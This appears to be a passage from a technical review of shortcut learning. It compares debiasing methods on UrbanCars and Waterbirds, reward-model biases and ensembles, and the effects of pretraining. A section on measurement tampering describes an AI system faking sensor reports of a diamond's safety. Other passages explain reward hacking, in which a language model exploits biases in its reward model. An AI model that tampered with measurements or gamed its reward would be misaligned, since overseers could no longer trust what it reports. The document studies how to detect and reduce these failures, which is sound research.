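Waterbirds has one known shortcut, so it can't show how a method affects a second one. To test this, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matches the car's type in 95% of training images. Only 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%) have a mismatch in both.

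The table shows test accuracy broken down by which cue is misleading, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. "Labels" are the shortcut labels each method used in training.

| Method | Labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | none | 82.3 | 93.7 | 61.2 |
| Learning from Failure | none | 85.6 | 78.8 | 34.0 |
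| JTT, first network trained for one pass | none | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | none | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 |
| Group DRO | background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO | both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DFR | background | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR | both | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| Group subsampling | background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
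| Group subsampling | both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

With labels only for the background, Group DRO gained 9.5 points on images with a misleading background but lost 17.3 on those with a misleading object. With labels only for the object, the pattern reversed. Subsampling with both sets of labels avoided the trade-off, but accuracy on the training distribution dropped from 97.6% to 71.1% because so few images remained.

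JTT's result depended on when its first network stopped training, and no single stopping time identified both shortcuts well. After one pass through the training data, that network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so it mostly made errors on images with misleading backgrounds. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and JTT protected against the object shortcut instead.

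Li and colleagues interpret the losses as increased reliance on the other shortcut, but Alavi's analysis shows that the losses can occur without any such increase. Suppose the car adds 1 point to the score for the right answer, while the background and the object each add or subtract 2. If only the object misleads, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the network is right. If training removes the background's influence, the background no longer offsets the object, so the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the network is wrong, even though the object's influence hasn't changed. When both cues mislead, the same training raises the total from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves.

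The subsampling results fit this explanation. Subsampling with background labels gave almost the same accuracy when only the object was misleading (56.2%) as when both cues were (56.8%), as expected if the background no longer mattered. Every method in the table also beat ERM when both cues were misleading. On Waterbirds-2S, Alavi randomised the backgrounds during training. Accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

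Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of image alteration, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another classifier determines how much weight each layer gets. The method reached 90.8% accuracy when both cues were misleading. It needs no shortcut labels, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them.

On ImageNet, methods that infer the shortcut didn't help even against a single shortcut. Adding a watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points for the ERM baseline, 26.2 for Learning from Failure, 26.4 for JTT and 26.0 for spectral decoupling. All four methods retrained only the last layer in this test.

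### The method families compared

None of these studies covers every family of methods, so the table below combines results from several. The gains for Group DRO, JTT and DFR come from Alavi's six datasets. The figure for spectral decoupling comes from UrbanCars with both cues misleading. The disagreement figures come from the independent tests in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, on the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples. An asterisk marks gains reported only in the method's own paper.

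| Family | Extra data in training | Extra data in selection | Compute | Worst-group gain over ERM, in points | Complete correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust objectives (Group DRO) | Group labels on all examples | Group labels | Under 5% more per step, but sometimes many more passes | 6 to 61, median 22 | Can't upweight groups that have no examples |
| Upweighting errors (JTT) | None | Group labels | Two training runs | −8 to 51, median 6 | No counterexamples to find |
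| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A small set with group labels | Usually the same set | Very low after ERM | 10 to 67, median 21 | Works if the network learned the core feature and the refitting data break the correlation |
| Penalties within one network | Usually none | Often group labels or shifted data | From almost nothing extra to several training stages | 33 for spectral decoupling; 43 on CelebA* | Mixed; spectral decoupling needs uneven margins |
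| Input-gradient penalties | None, or unlabeled images in the later version | Target labels to pick a model | Many small models, compared in pairs | No common test; 1 to 2 in average accuracy on photographs* | Works on small collages, fails on larger ones |
| Disagreement on unlabeled data | Unlabeled images in which the cues conflict | A few target labels or inspection | About twice ERM for DivDis; one full network after another for D-BAT | 38 for D-BAT, 40 for DivDis | Designed for it, but depends on the mix rate and the pretrained network |

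The gains in different rows are not directly comparable. In Alavi's tests, ERM starts at 20.0% on UrbanCars and 74.1% on Waterbirds, so a method has far more room to improve on UrbanCars. The disagreement methods were also tested without counterexamples, a setting where the other families are weakest.

### Why headline gains shrink

A weak baseline can account for much of a reported gain. On the worst group of the original Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues measured 51.1% for ERM, while Idrissi and colleagues measured 85.5% after tuning. A new method that scores 90% gains 39 points over the first figure but less than 5 over the second. Scores for specialised methods also vary between papers. With both sets of labels, DFR reached 44.5% on UrbanCars in tests by Li and colleagues when both cues were misleading, while Alavi reports 86.9% for the dataset's worst group. The choice of refitting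 data could explain the difference, since the smallest training groups have 10 images each and the balanced validation set has about 60 per group.

Researchers can also select models using information that a user wouldn't have, such as the test data in the experiments on spectral decoupling and input-gradient penalties. Even when they use only a validation set, its labels usually mark the same shortcut that defines the test groups, so they tune the method against the failure they will measure. A realistic validation set may be too small to give almost any guidance. With two images per minority group, as in the April 2026 study, accuracy on each of those groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

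The test groups are also often small. UrbanCars has only 500 test images, according to the 2023 supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which leaves about 125 for each of the three conditions in the table above. For an accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is around 7 points. JTT's drop from 86.4% to 82.6% on misleading objects could be chance, but Group DRO's drop to 69.1% almost certainly isn't. In the reproducibility study's harder test on blond hair, RR-ClArC scored 55.8% and CFKD 52.1% on a group of 165 photographs, a difference of six images. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images.

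Many papers develop and test their methods on the same few datasets. Park and colleagues compared their method with two recent ones, PDE and ElRep, which have published worst-group accuracies above 90% on CelebA. On MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, PDE scored 78.1% and ElRep 72.1%, both below ERM's 82.6%. Park and colleagues ran PDE and ElRep on MetaShift themselves, so better tuning might close some of the gap, but a user with a new dataset would face the same tuning problem.

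## Do these methods carry over to language models and reward models?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Language models also rely on shortcuts, as do the reward models that score their responses during training, but researchers have tested fewer of the methods on them, with mixed results. Penalties meant to make small language models differ from one another did no better than ordinary ensembles. Training heads to disagree worked well on one task where the shortcut was completely correlated with the label. For reward models, ensembles help unless their members share an error, and the most reliable corrections require someone to identify the bias first.

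### Diversifying small language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so it chooses among thousands of options, while most of the classifiers above chose between two. Yunis trained ensembles of six small language models on BabiStories, a set of stories in simple language, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the vocabulary but covers different topics. The measure was cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the ensemble gives to the correct token, so lower is better.

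Six models trained from different random weights did better on Wikipedia than one model three times as wide, although they did slightly worse on new stories. The thesis doesn't list the wide model's loss, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Yunis then tried to improve on the random ensemble by training the models one after another and pushing each to differ from an earlier one:

| Change to training | Versions tried | Loss on Wikipedia |
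|---|---|---|
| None (random ensemble) | 1 | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations (CKA) | 5 | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Negative correlation learning | 3 | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong | 2 | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure about | 2 | 7.65 |

CKA is the similarity measure that had improved Yunis's image ensembles. Negative correlation learning subtracts a reward from the loss when a model's predictions differ from the ensemble's average. The last two changes multiply each token's loss by a weight such as

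$$w = 1+\gamma\,(1-p_{\text{earlier}}),$$

where $p_{\text{earlier}}$ is the probability that an earlier model gave to the correct token. With $\gamma = 10$, the largest value tried, a token that got 5% counts seven times as much as one that got 95%.

None of these changes made a clear difference. The standard deviations are 0.01 to 0.05, and the thesis reports losses of 7.65 and 7.68 in different tables for what appears to be the same ensemble. Weighting the models differently for each token didn't help either.

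Yunis attributes the CKA result to the models satisfying the penalty without changing their predictions. Their representations became less similar, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed about as similar as in a random ensemble. An image network that separates ten classes has spare capacity for a different solution, whereas a language model never reaches zero error and so needs most of its capacity for the task itself.

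The other methods act on the predictions directly, so they need a different explanation. Negative correlation learning also rewards a model for departing from a correct answer. Yunis suggests that hard tokens may already determine most of what a model learns from the full dataset. If so, giving them extra weight leads to much the same solution.

This is a weak test of whether diversity could help larger models. A loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens, so all these ensembles predicted Wikipedia very badly. The test also has no known shortcut, and a model could have learned a more robust feature without lowering the average loss much.

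### Repeating the examples with hard features

Upweighting has worked better in fine-tuning, where a pretrained language model trains further on a narrower task. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find weights where small changes barely raise the loss. SAM often generalises better than standard optimisers, but on a model with 2.7 billion parameters it took more than six times as long and used twice the memory.

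They argue that SAM helps because it learns features at more similar speeds. In their simplified transformer, ordinary gradient descent takes time roughly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$ to learn a feature of strength $\lambda$, so a feature half as strong takes about four times as long. They prove that SAM makes these times more even, but they don't prove by how much. Their equations imply that the change is small when the starting weights are small, because the times under SAM are then also nearly proportional to $1/\lambda^2$.

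Their cheaper alternative changes the data:

1. Fine-tune a small proxy model, with 70 million parameters, for a third of a pass through the data, and record every example's loss at five points.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters by how their losses changed.
3. Duplicate the examples in the cluster with the higher average loss, or have a language model rephrase them.
4. Fine-tune the larger target model on the enlarged dataset.

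This method resembles Just Train Twice, but it selects examples with a high early loss instead of those the model gets wrong. On MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 maths problems with solutions, the proxy model classified about 38% of the examples as hard. Duplicating them improved all four target models (0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters) by up to 18% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 47%.

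The extra training steps don't explain the gain, because duplicating the same number of random examples made little difference and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy. Rephrasing hard examples helped less than copying them exactly, possibly because only about half of the rephrased versions still counted as hard. Combining the two worked best.

It is less clear that the models stopped relying on shortcuts, because Gangavarapu and colleagues measured accuracy on six maths benchmarks and did not test the models on problems where a known shortcut fails. As with Just Train Twice, some of the upweighted examples may simply be unusual or wrong. They also reported the checkpoint that had the highest average accuracy on those same benchmarks, which biases the absolute scores upward.

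### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering detection is a much closer match to the problem of complete correlation. Suppose several sensors monitor a diamond in a vault, and a predictor learns to predict whether they will all report that it is safe. An AI system that controls the vault could produce those reports by keeping the diamond safe, or it could lose the diamond and tamper with the sensors. The predictor has to tell these two cases apart.

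Each dataset in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) has trusted examples, where the measurements are always accurate, and harder untrusted ones, where tampering may have occurred. On the trusted examples, the outcome is good exactly when the measurements look good, so a predictor can match the labels by learning to detect either one.

Daniels and colleagues treated the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones as unlabeled target data. They tested DivDis and their own method, ACE, on two of the datasets, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. ACE makes two heads disagree only on selected examples. They scored each method by its AUC for telling real successes from fake ones.

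Choosing a head is easy here because the cues can conflict in only one direction. The AI system has no reason to tamper when the outcome is good, so wherever the heads disagree, the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. ACE therefore trains the heads to disagree only in that direction, and the head to keep is the one that predicts "bad" in those cases. This asymmetry is a problem for DivDis, which rewards independent predictions. If every good outcome comes with good measurements, correct predictions of the two can't be independent.

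ACE and DivDis both beat the baselines on both datasets, and ACE beat DivDis, by a wider margin on the dataset of generated stories. But the best method on both was a probe for evidence of tampering, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond dataset. The probe uses inconsistencies between the measurements, which can occur when tampering partly fails. ACE and DivDis don't use these inconsistencies, so they might be more useful against a system whose tampering never produces them, although the experiment didn't include one.

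The setup was also favourable to ACE, because its lower bound on the mix rate, 0.1, roughly matched the share of fake successes among the untrusted examples, about 10%. The untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, so the heads could disagree based on which set an example comes from.

### Why reward models learn shortcuts

Human approval is also an imperfect measurement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Training minimizes the logistic loss on the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

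People often prefer responses that are longer, are better formatted or agree with them, partly because these properties tend to accompany quality. A reward model can lower its loss by scoring these properties instead of quality.

Training the language model to get high scores then creates the distribution shift. If length raises the score, responses get longer until length no longer indicates quality, a failure known as reward hacking. A small bias can therefore matter more in a reward model than in an image classifier, because training pushes the language model toward responses that exploit it.

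### Which biases remain

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. They also tried to remove each bias by editing the model's features. To find a direction for verbosity, for example, they subtracted the average features of concise correct answers from those of verbose correct answers and scaled the result to length one. If $h$ is a response's feature vector and $p$ is this direction, the edited features are

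$$h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

| Bias | Result across the five models | Does the edit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favours long answers; several newer ones favour short answers, even wrong ones | Yes |
| Stated uncertainty | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Yes |
| Position | Preferences shift by 2% to 28% with the order of the options | Yes, in three models |
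| Agreement with the user | The models side with a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases | Not without losing useful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | Correlation with the score is about 0.1 on average, up to 0.4 for some styles | No |

The length result shows that correcting a bias can create the opposite one. The newer models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they then penalised correct answers for being long. The agreement figures cover only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer doesn't explain them.

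Removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve the chosen answers much. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, the edit reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias towards agreeing with the user is hard to remove with the edit because the direction that represents agreement also carries information about whether the answer is right. Last-layer retraining struggles with features that respond to both cues for much the same reason.

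### Do ensembles of reward models help?

Reward models that make different mistakes may not all overrate the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. The experiments combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the lowest score and the penalized mean prevented reward hacking entirely, but the plain mean failed when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced reward hacking, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

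These experiments measured quality with another, "gold" reward model, so they couldn't reveal a bias in that model. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better if their members already differed before reward-model training. But all the members shared some errors, which the language model could still exploit.

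Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared errors matter. If $J$ reward models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, four models are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two independent ones. In tests with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5.

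Disagreement between reward models can't reveal the part of their error that they all share. If every model overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long responses really were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of quality from outside the models.

Ensembling reward models helped only slightly in a test where they chose between 32 answers to each maths problem. Ensembles of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. Averaging the scores of all five led to a correct choice on 10.0% of the problems, while a perfect judge would have reached about 37%. More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat averaging. The answers came from a very weak language model that solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

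### Learning representations without the bias

Reward-model ensembles, Yunis's penalties, DivDis and ACE are all meant to make several predictors differ from one another. The edit by Fein and colleagues instead removes a bias that someone has named. Two recent methods train a single reward model on a filtered representation, and only one of them requires someone to name the bias.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes CARD, a method that needs a label for the unwanted property, such as whether a response contains a phrase of agreement. CARD compresses each text into two sets of numbers, and a decoder must be able to reconstruct the text from both sets together. A penalty makes the first set statistically independent of the unwanted property, and the reward model receives only that set as input.

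In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied the better response in training but not always in testing. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data weakened or reversed this link. These are the lowest accuracies across all test conditions:

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
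| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is more robust, though still not very accurate. Much of its gain on the shoe reviews seems to come from compressing the text rather than from separating out the bias. The standard model reached 31%, a reward model given both sets of numbers reached 55%, and CARD reached 60%. Separating out the bias did reduce a direct measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15.

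Ng and colleagues also prove that the bias does not have to be labeled if several people provide the preferences, each of them values all the right properties, and no bias is common to all of them. They did not test this version. The last condition would fail if people in general preferred longer answers, a problem similar to that of an ensemble whose members all make the same error.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the reward model's features into two parts without naming a specific bias, and computes the reward from the first part. Training fits a second predictor to predict the preference from the other part, and changes the features so that this predictor fails. An information bottleneck limits how much information the first part can hold.

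It isn't obvious why CausalRM's split would remove a shortcut. If a phrase predicts the preference in training, making the second part uninformative pushes the phrase out of that part, and training on the preference loss favors keeping it in the first part. Most of the benefit may come from the bottleneck. In one test, a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, but equally often in both kinds of test response. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM (an earlier method with a bottleneck but no split), and 1.7 for CausalRM.

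When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 94% of the time, a correlation about as strong as the one in Waterbirds. The training data therefore included counterexamples to the shortcut, and the result doesn't show that CausalRM could resist a shortcut without them.

A language model trained with CausalRM reached 89.6% accuracy on new types of maths problem, compared with 83.1% for one trained with a standard reward model and 88.5% for the best competing method. InfoRM had resisted the planted stock phrase fairly well, but the language model trained with InfoRM scored only 49.9%, down from 80.0% before RLHF. That model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, so InfoRM was still vulnerable to shortcuts other than the planted one.

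## Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for these methods?

Large-scale pretraining solves part of the problem. Pretrained networks often already represent the core feature, and some do well on standard benchmarks without training on the biased dataset. However, fine-tuning on biased data can still teach a pretrained network to rely on the shortcut, and pretraining data also contain shortcuts. Using a larger network doesn't reliably prevent shortcut learning from either source.

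### The case for yes

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A collection of billions of web images almost certainly has far more, so pretraining on it exposes a network to many counterexamples that Waterbirds lacks. Pretraining also gives the network useful features to start from, which helps explain why ERM did so much better on Waterbirds from ImageNet weights than from random ones in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

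Some pretrained networks don't need the biased training set at all. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions. One part, $\phi_I$, turns an image into a vector, another part, $\phi_T$, does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify an image without further training ("zero-shot"), the model compares it with a short text $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a jeep", and picks the closest match:

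$$f(x)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\left(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c)\right).$$

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. The best one reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA, close to the 86.9% and 89.9% that DFR achieved with group labels in Alavi's tests. The comparison favors zero-shot use, because this model had the best test results of the 194 and is a much stronger network than the ResNet-50 that Alavi trained.

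*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, and that larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text.

### How pretraining could change the preferred feature

The compression account by Marty and colleagues gives a reason to expect such gains. Pretraining could shorten the description of the robust rule, because the network's weights already contain much of it. The learner would then need less data to switch from the spurious rule to the robust one.

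In Waterbirds, for example, knowing only the background leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label. If the bird rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the background rule, a learner would need about 8,200 images before it switched to the bird rule, and Waterbirds has only 4,795. If pretraining reduced the difference to 500 bits, about 2,050 images would be enough.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed to measure how long a rule's description is. They used the speed at which a network learns it:

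1. Build a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label.
2. Train networks on growing amounts of these data, and measure each network's loss on the examples that come next.
3. Add up how much these losses exceed those of the final network:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\right].$$

Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before example $i$, and $p_N$ is the final network. A feature that a network learns from a few examples has a short description. The researchers used description lengths to predict the dataset size at which networks would switch between features on their handwritten digits with colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

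These networks started from random weights, so the role of pretraining is only a suggestion. Pretraining on photographs could also make backgrounds easier to describe, and then the difference between the two rules might not shrink. Pretraining could likewise make it easier to describe complicated cues that hold only for the training sources, and the learner would then adopt them sooner.

When the bird and the background are completely correlated, more data can't help, and pretraining would produce the right rule only if it made the bird easier to describe than the background.

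### Larger models or better data?

If broad pretraining were enough, scaling it up should steadily reduce reliance on shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images. For UrbanCars, the texts named types of car, such as "sedan" for city cars and "pickup" for country cars, so that the words "urban" and "country" would not draw attention to the background. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

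| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of pieces it divides an image into | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size predicts ordinary accuracy well but barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. ImageNet accuracy also predicts it poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

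Large models also tend to have more training data and newer designs, so the researchers compared 26 pairs of models, drawn from 11 sets, that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and equal in one.

This average is weak evidence that size does harm. The 26 pairs are not independent, because a set of four models supplies six of them. The average loss also comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Without their nine pairs, the larger model is 1.5 points better on average. Accuracy can also vary erratically with size. In one set, it went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. A larger model is therefore not reliably more robust, but these results give little reason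 to expect it to be less robust.

Sarridis and colleagues also separated the UrbanCars images by which cues were misleading:

| Images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models seem to have the greatest advantage on images where the surroundings help identify the object, perhaps because they are better at using context. Models trained on more data are more accurate on all four kinds of image, as we would expect if larger datasets contain more unusual combinations of objects and surroundings.

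Data quality may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In the main comparison, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about 2 billion images, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the study classes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the two averages cover different network designs. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7%. The average was 62.0% both for models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, and for those trained on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of the same size from the same source. In seven comparisons that held the design fixed, however, curated and larger datasets tended to do better.

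Zero-shot results also depend on the wording of the text prompts. A model that labels too many cars "country" will fail on city cars even if it ignores the background, so low worst-group accuracy isn't always due to a shortcut. With 80 standard text templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still below the 0.49 correlation for data size.

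### Can pretraining correct a biased fine-tuning set?

Most users fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data, which reintroduces the biased dataset. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning set but doesn't correct biases within that set.

Their argument starts from a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together form a subspace $W$. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

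$$\hat w = w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and the second term is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to $W$. For example, if every training photograph was taken in daylight, an input that measures darkness is always zero. Its weight never receives a gradient, so it keeps the value that pretraining gave it. Pretraining can therefore affect predictions at night, while the fine-tuning data alone determine predictions in daylight.

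To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy by measuring *effective robustness*. This is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from a model trained from scratch that does equally well on the original data. If models trained from scratch that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 68% on a shifted test set, a pretrained model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 7 points.

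They then made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two changed only how often familiar things occurred. In one, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while every test image had a random tint. The other changed how common the classes were. The remaining two introduced something at test time that was absent from training, tints in one and upside-down images in the other. Fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model showed substantial effective robustness to the new tints and the upside-down images, but almost none to the misleading tints or the changed class frequencies.

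Natural shifts gave a similar result. Across 55 pretrained models, the highest effective robustness was 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the original ImageNet. Some of the same models gained far more on sketches of ImageNet objects. The pretrained models had a larger advantage on the sketches that least resembled ImageNet photographs.

These results seem to conflict with the large gain that pretraining gives on Waterbirds, where the training set already contains every combination of bird and background. Part of the explanation is that a pretrained network can do much better on the worst group because it recognises birds better, and effective robustness doesn't count that gain. A network with good features can also learn more from a few counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues that explains the robustness of pretrained language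 models this way, and they consider such learning a form of extrapolation. This fits Waterbirds, whose 56 training images of waterbirds on land show only a few of the ways such birds can look.

The theorem also has a less obvious consequence for complete correlation. Take again the images that consist of a background number and a bird number, with +1 for water and −1 for land. If the two always match, every training input is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and each gradient step changes both weights equally. Their difference therefore never changes. The theorem requires some label errors, since otherwise the weights would grow forever. With 1.8% of labels wrong, the two weights end up with a sum of about 4:

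| Starting weights | Final weights | Score for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 3) | +2, correct |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | −2, wrong |

The starting weights determine the outcome here because the training set contains no images with conflicting cues. If it contained a few, all three classifiers would end at the same weights. Pretraining might therefore matter most when the cues are completely correlated, but it helps only if the starting weights already favour the bird.

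### Does fine-tuning keep using the core feature?

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tests this question directly with CLIP on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of training images.

| Use of CLIP | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| New last layer, ordinary training | 61.6 | 24.5 |
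| New last layer, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 72.6 | 23.8 |
| New last layer with DFR | 91.3 | – |

DFR's result shows that CLIP's features contain enough information to recognise the birds, but ordinary training on the same features doesn't make good use of it. When bird type and background are completely correlated, CLIP performs much worse after training on Waterbirds than it does with no training on the dataset. As in the ImageNet networks, features are learned but not used, even though CLIP's pretraining is far broader.

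The new last layer may contribute to this failure, since it starts with no information about which features matter. In the two-number example, this corresponds to starting at (0, 0), where a background signal slightly stronger than the bird's would determine the prediction whenever the two disagree. Averaging the fine-tuned network's weights with the original's is a common way to preserve robustness, but it reached only 22.0% under complete correlation.

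Fine-tuning can also make a model less robust when the dataset is large and varied. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after researchers fitted a new last layer on ImageNet, even though CLIP's features stayed fixed.

Language models can acquire shortcuts in fine-tuning too. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, which had already trained on 3 trillion tokens, to complete facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence structure, meaning a fixed order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the same facts with a sentence structure from another area:

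| Model size (parameters) | Usual structure | Another area's structure | Usual structure, key words replaced by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models gave the expected answer even when the sentence no longer made sense, as long as its structure was familiar. They often failed when only the structure changed. The larger models and the instruction-tuned versions also had this problem.

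Some of the drop may come from ambiguous questions, however. Shaib and colleagues used vague wording, along the lines of "X has an established relationship with Y", to avoid giving the subject area away. This left the sentence structure as one of the few clues to which fact about X was wanted, so the structure was not purely a spurious cue.

### Does pretraining add shortcuts of its own?

OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, but its accuracy on Waterbirds still depended on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it zero-shot and found that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. CLIP never used the Waterbirds training set, so its errors can't come from there. CLIPpy, trained on 12 million images, was less sensitive to the background, but it also has a different design, so this doesn't show that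 more data makes the problem worse.

Models can be less accurate in unusual surroundings for reasons other than the background. CounterAnimals is a set of natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings, and CLIP models do worse on the uncommon ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested a method that isolates the animal from its background. It made almost no difference for two CLIP models whose accuracy gaps between common and uncommon settings were about 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces many of the errors to unusual viewpoints, differences in the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species.

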